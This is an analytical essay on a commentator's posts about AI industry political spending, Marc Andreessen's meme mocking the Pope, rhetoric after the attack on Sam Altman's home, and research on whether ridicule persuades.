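A year after the thread, the federal safety rules that Eth worried about were still stalled. An industry veto could explain this, but so could Congress's usual gridlock. The industry hadn't obtained its national override of state laws either. Eth had also predicted that most elected officials would become nervous even to criticise the industry. That had proved wrong by the autumn of 2026, when candidates were attacking one another over data centres.

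### Was the forecast wrong?

Eth had written "unless something changes", and much did change, including salience, which rose as he had said it might. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project published a poll of voters in the districts of the draft bill's two authors, in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. Majorities said they would be less willing to support a candidate who endorsed proposals like the bill. The poll roughly measures what Eth meant by salience, but the group campaigns against large technology companies, and people asked about a single issue tend to exaggerate how much it would affect their vote.

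The other change was the arrival of organised, funded opposition, which Eth's thread leaves out entirely. Some of that money came from within the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to Public First, and the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. OpenAI's staff were divided too. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network that OpenAI's president was funding. Eth nonetheless treats the industry as one donor with one set of interests.

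Eth's conditional argument about salience has held up well, but his prediction of dominance has not. The prediction isn't flatly wrong, because he added "unless something changes", but with that clause and no date, almost no outcome could disprove it. It would have been more useful if he had said how much salience would have to rise, or what rival donors could do.

Leading the Future may also have brought some of this on itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told The Intercept, Sledge's publication, that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Eth's rule applied to savvy donors, who keep quiet about their own issue. Leading the Future kept AI out of its attack ads but mentioned it in its press releases. One LessWrong commenter eventually decided that the group wasn't as skilled as Fairshake and became less concerned.

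The thread may still be right about rules on testing frontier models or preventing loss of control. Much of the public anger in 2026 was about data centres and jobs, and a politician can respond to it with a bill about electricity prices. The rules on testing and control could continue to get little public attention even when AI as a whole gets a lot, and donors might still get their way on them.

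### Brockman's donations and the sockpuppet allegations

Eth later posted about Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. Brockman and his wife, Anna, separately gave $25 million to Leading the Future. In late December 2025 Brockman explained on X that the couple had begun making political contributions. According to Business Insider (2026), he wrote that the government must "work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" so that AI is developed responsibly and the country stays competitive. It's hard to see what influence the MAGA Inc. donation gained, since the White House became more interested in regulating the most advanced models over the following months.

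In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donate speak for themselves. But a Leading the Future operative had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The two accounts can't both be right, though the operative may have been exaggerating.

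In May, before the statement, Eth had suggested that OpenAI's denials were meant for its own employees, because nobody in Washington believed them. Transformer reported that employees had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting that month and were pleased when the statement came out. This gives Eth's suggestion some support, since it shows that employees were one audience for the statement, but it doesn't show that they were the main one.

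Eth also posted about alleged sockpuppet accounts, which are run under false identities to make an opinion look independent or an opponent look bad. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, published the allegations in June 2026. In the headline of its summary, the Tech Oversight Project accused Leading the Future of funding "false-flag calls for violence", which would be posts designed to make critics of AI look dangerous. The text makes the weaker claim that anonymous accounts were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, and says that almost the only people spreading their posts were its affiliates, including Vlasto, and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Its examples are personal attacks and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics, and none is a call for violence. Sharing a post doesn't establish who wrote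 it or paid for it, so this evidence suggests a link to Leading the Future's circle but doesn't prove the claim about funding.

Leading the Future's most relevant public reply was to an earlier story, in which Lorenz reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to promote the messages of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, didn't deny the campaign. He defended an "all-of-the-above communications strategy" and accused "dark money doomer groups" of spreading misinformation. Lehane had given OpenAI's position, "That's not OpenAI," to reporters some weeks before the sockpuppet story.

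No legislator, official or donor is known to have cited Eth's thread or acted on it. The people who organised against Leading the Future could learn its plans from its own announcements, and news outlets had compared it to Fairshake before Eth posted.

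## Mocking Marc Andreessen, and the case against mockery

Two months after Eth's election thread, Andreessen, whose firm was helping to fund Leading the Future, picked a fight with the Pope. On 7 November 2025, Leo XIV wrote on X that technological innovation can be a way to take part in divine creation, and that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. He therefore called on people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work".

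Andreessen reposted this with a screenshot of a GQ journalist looking sceptical. The screenshot came from an interview in which she asked the actress Sydney Sweeney about a controversial jeans advertisement, and people were already sharing it to mock her questions as preachy. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* credits a user called @growing_daniel with starting the backlash by replying, "Don't mock the pope." Some Christians were offended, while other people took the meme as more nonsense from Andreessen. He deleted it along with several days of other posts, and unfollowed some accounts, including the musician Grimes, who had praised the Pope's message.

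The Pope soon posted about AI again, writing that technology had brought significant benefits but that human dignity had to remain a priority. The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Thinks It's Bigger Than God* (2025) says he declined to take the bait, though he didn't mention Andreessen and may never have seen the meme.

### What Eth posted

Eth joined in that weekend. He wrote that Andreessen was "so dogmatically against working on decreasing risks from AI" that he was now mocking the Pope. Eth quoted two phrases from the Pope's post and imagined Andreessen's reaction to it: "this is an attack on me and everything I stand for".

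Eth's joke relies mostly on the quotation. Andreessen's meme is funny only to someone who already finds the Pope preachy, and the two phrases Eth quoted are so mild that it's hard to see what anyone could object to. The punchline is the imaginary reaction, since only someone with a guilty conscience would take a general call for morality personally. Eth left out the Pope's praise of innovation, which would have made Andreessen's scorn look even odder.

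The quotations are accurate, but the part about "decreasing risks from AI" is Eth's interpretation. The Pope had asked for justice, solidarity and reverence for life, and Andreessen may just have disliked a religious leader instructing engineers. Eth's reading has some support, because Andreessen had earlier described attempts to put ethical limits on technology as part of a "mass demoralization campaign", according to Gizmodo.

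Eth was less convincing an hour and a half later, when he wrote that Andreessen was "really doubling down on mocking Catholics". Making fun of the Pope's opinions about AI isn't the same as making fun of Catholics. The deleted posts apparently included an AI-generated video of the Pope, which may be what Eth had in mind.

Zvi Mowshowitz then wrote a newsletter post about the episode, and the post also appeared on LessWrong. He quoted Eth in four places, beginning with the restatement and the imaginary reaction. His readers could therefore follow Eth's commentary without using X, even after Andreessen had deleted the posts it was about. Mowshowitz wanted a record that people could link to later.

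Mowshowitz also turned Eth's joke into a literal accusation in his newsletter. Eth had put words in Andreessen's mouth that readers could take as comic exaggeration, but Mowshowitz wrote that being a good person really is against everything Andreessen stands for. He admitted this was uncharitable but was confident it was accurate.

Gizmodo, the Tech Oversight Project and Clarence-Smith all covered the story without mentioning Eth. He amplified and interpreted a backlash that someone else had started.

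### Were people afraid to criticise Andreessen?

An X user called Spor was surprised that a bad meme about the Pope had been enough to turn people in technology against Andreessen. Spor thought Andreessen's reaction was mostly to blame, and that nobody would have cared if he hadn't deleted posts and blocked people. Eth thought instead that "everyone already hated Andreessen" but that people in technology had been scared to say so until enough others did, and this episode happened to cross that threshold.

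Suppose a hundred people privately dislike a powerful investor. One is willing to criticise him alone, another will once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. Until the first person speaks, everyone stays quiet and the investor looks popular. After that, all hundred eventually criticise him, although nobody has changed their mind. This would explain how such a trivial provocation could have a large effect. The fear is plausible too, since many founders may one day want Andreessen's money.

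Gizmodo's account of the reaction fits the theory badly, and "everyone" was at least an exaggeration. The complaints had no coherent theme, and Andreessen may have had more defenders than critics. A partner at Sequoia Capital, another large venture capital firm, called him "brilliant and principled".

If Eth was right, criticism should also have continued once people saw that it was safe. Wilkins reports one later example in *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*. John O'Farrell, a former general partner at the firm, wrote a New York Times essay criticising his old colleagues in the industry for putting AI hype before the common good. But O'Farrell had already left the firm, which may fully explain his candour. Public criticism from founders who still hoped for the firm's money would be better evidence.

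### "Status games"

Mike Solana, who founded the technology publication Pirate Wires, guessed that almost nobody who had "furiously defended the pope last night" went to mass the next morning. He put the crowd's outrage down to "status games" and didn't name Eth. Some of the crowd were enjoying themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, joked that the Pope making Andreessen "shut up for one day" was a miracle that made him question his atheism.

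However, people don't need to be Catholic to agree that engineers should think about right and wrong. Mowshowitz made much the same point, saying that he and others supported the Pope because they agreed with him. That's fair, but he was asking for charity he hadn't shown Andreessen, whose meme he attributed to deliberate cruelty. Eth's word "dogmatically" is uncharitable in the same way. Nobody can tell someone's motive from a single meme, and it's always possible to guess that an opponent's motive is bad.

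Dan Elton, another X user, defended the jokes themselves. He was dismayed that Andreessen had given in to political correctness by deleting "funny light hearted tweets", and he asked what people could still laugh at if they couldn't laugh at the Pope. He didn't name Eth either. Eth can hardly object to jokes about powerful people. He complained about what Andreessen had chosen to mock, and in the posts Mowshowitz quoted he doesn't ask Andreessen to delete anything. Elton still has a point about crowds, which can silence people without anyone demanding it. One user quoted by Gizmodo cheerfully credited "bullying" with the deletions.

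This kind of exchange may also harm the side that wins it. A LessWrong user wrote that people on the safety side, too, were slowly slipping into a tribal conflict with accelerationists, centred on Twitter, and that this could damage the community's judgement and perhaps AI policy. Likes and reposts come mostly from people who already agree, so an account that mocks the other side gets little warning when a joke is unfair.

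Eth's posts about Andreessen don't seem purely tribal, since he attacked Andreessen while defending most people in Silicon Valley. When another user described Silicon Valley as being in a "performative cruelty phase", Eth replied that Andreessen was much crueller than the typical person there. He also said the backlash had made him feel better about where the technology community was heading.

A more serious problem is that none of this was about AI. Eth concluded that people "shouldn't confuse vice with competence", since being rude and subversive doesn't mean someone has anything intelligent to say. That's true, but being rude doesn't make someone wrong either. Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths. Answering him requires comparing the lives that faster progress might save with the risks it might bring, which Eth's posts that weekend don't attempt.

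Andreessen's character does matter to some narrower questions, such as whether to take his word for something or accept his investment. Mowshowitz defended his newsletter post on these grounds and linked to detailed rebuttals of Andreessen's arguments. But he wrote that he felt bad about spending most of a post on how horribly someone had behaved, and that ideally nobody would ever do so.

In a dispute the same month, Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, found an error in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. She had written that a data centre used 1,000 times as much water as a city of 88,000 people, when it actually used about 22% as much. Hao promptly corrected it, but Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* says that the insults continued and that all sides were "equally insufferable". Still, the correction fixed a claim that people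 might have relied on, whereas Andreessen took down his posts but gave no sign of having changed his mind.

### Eth on tone

In March 2023, Eth wrote that the angry tone of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky had irritated him at first, but that his irritation had turned to approval. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known advocates of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and he later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eth's experience suggests that an angry piece can do some good even if it annoys readers at first.

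But Eth already shared much of Yudkowsky's concern about AI, so he had a reason to reconsider the essay. An undecided reader who felt the same irritation might have stopped reading.

In the same month, Eth criticised the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation that had just published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. So he doesn't only criticise accelerationists, which is better evidence against the charge of group loyalty than his own account of his motives would be.

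Many of his jokes don't attack anyone. Six days after the Andreessen posts, he wrote that if you jog in a certain pair of sneakers "it's called a training run", which is also the term for training an AI model. In July 2025, when Meta was offering AI researchers enormous pay, he remarked that Mark Zuckerberg's $300 million estate in Hawaii cost about a third as much as one researcher. The joke makes fun of the absurd price of talent rather than Zuckerberg, who could probably laugh at it.

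Approving humour can also reach a much larger audience than Eth's posts do. In 2026 the Pope issued a long document calling for robust AI regulation. *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel* (Fauria, 2026) reports that Saint Hoax, an Instagram meme account with more than 3 million followers, shared a video about it with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)".

### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

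The argument about tone became more serious on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). Two days later, police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun near the house, but OpenAI said the shooting had no connection to Altman.

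In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) reports that the suspect in the first attack had posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Pause AI condemned the attack and said none of the messages explicitly called for violence.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the rhetoric of safety advocates. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk could radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody called for violence. She had made the same argument in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, after a co-founder of another group, Stop AI, disappeared. The group said he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. He had earlier said OpenAI's work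 was equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone on earth.

This is a reason to be careful about telling frightened people that particular companies are murdering them. It doesn't show how much the rhetoric contributed, since many people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. Weiss-Blatt doesn't name Eth in either place, and her criticism fits him poorly. His 2023 introduction gives "decent odds" of advanced AI within decades and lists useful work people can do, rather than saying that everyone is about to die.

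Her own side also ridicules opponents and guesses at their motives. In the week of the Pope's post, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited her research while claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, dismisses Yudkowsky as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Safety advocates can fairly call this inconsistent, but it doesn't justify their doing the same. In an online discussion about whether to insult Dean Ball, one commenter pointed out that an ineffective tactic doesn't become effective because someone else uses it.

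Ball said people had called him a mass murderer every time he wrote about existential risk in recent months. He associated this sort of language with the Pause AI and Stop AI fringe and thought it had always had the potential to cause violence. Yudkowsky replied that discussion of important matters shouldn't be constrained by what a madman might do. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, a weekly briefing that collected these reactions, also quotes the writer Kyle Chayka, who pointed out that the industry had spent years telling people its products might threaten their jobs and their existence.

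The two sides were partly answering different questions. In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) argues that people aren't morally responsible for violence they neither supported nor meant to encourage, but that it's still reasonable to ask which kinds of speech make violence more likely. He applies this to the industry as well. Yudkowsky's warnings might provoke an angry person, but so might the sight of rich people blocking regulation, and Wright sees no reason to give the warnings more weight.

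In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, written after the attack, Mowshowitz asked people worried about AI to stop calling their opponents "murderers" or "evil", even if they think those words are accurate. He also said they should have very strong evidence before telling people that they don't believe what they are saying. But he defended plain statements about the danger, including high estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone.

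Eth's posts about Andreessen don't break the rule on name-calling. He called Andreessen cruel and rude, which is harsh but gives nobody a reason to hurt him. Eth came closer to breaking the rule about sincerity a month after the attack, when he suggested that OpenAI's denials about its super PAC were really meant for its own staff. He had some grounds for that, but he was still telling readers that OpenAI didn't expect to be believed.

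### Does ridicule persuade?

Nobody seems to have tested Eth's posts on readers, but psychologists have run experiments on ridicule and rudeness. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, randomly assigned 813 Hungarians to messages about well-known conspiracy theories. One message gave rational arguments against the theories, another ridiculed the people who believe them, and a third encouraged empathy with the people the theories blame. Argument and ridicule both reduced belief, while empathy had no effect.

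Effects in this field are usually modest. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, reports that preparing people to resist persuasion tactics lowered their belief by 0.3 to 0.56 standard deviations in three comparisons. Most other exercises of that type had smaller effects.

The Hungarian result is mildly encouraging for Eth, but his case is very different. The experiment dealt with conspiracy theories, while much of accelerationism is a forecast about risks and benefits, which nobody can refute the way they can refute a false story about the past. The experimenters also ridiculed believers in general, whereas Eth mocked one famous man. And since rational argument worked too, the experiment gives no reason to prefer ridicule.

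Rudeness may also shrink a speaker's audience. In the experiments reported in *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say*, participants who read uncivil tweets from politicians were less interested in hearing more from them, even if the politicians belonged to their own party. In an analysis that allowed for the tweets just seeming immature or unsophisticated, the effect through perceived incivility was still −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.12). The experiments measured interest in the speaker, so they don't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

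Politeness may not change opinions either. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) describes an experiment in which a better approach to an argument produced better replies and made people more open to other views, but it found no evidence that their political attitudes changed.

These results can all be true. The Hungarian experimenters showed the ridicule to people who had agreed to take part, but someone on X can scroll past or unfollow. A mocking post might therefore persuade some readers while driving others away before they see a better argument. How many it drives away probably depends on how uncivil they find it. Eth's restatement of the Pope's post relies on the Pope's own words, so it should drive away fewer undecided readers than the claim that everyone already hated Andreessen.
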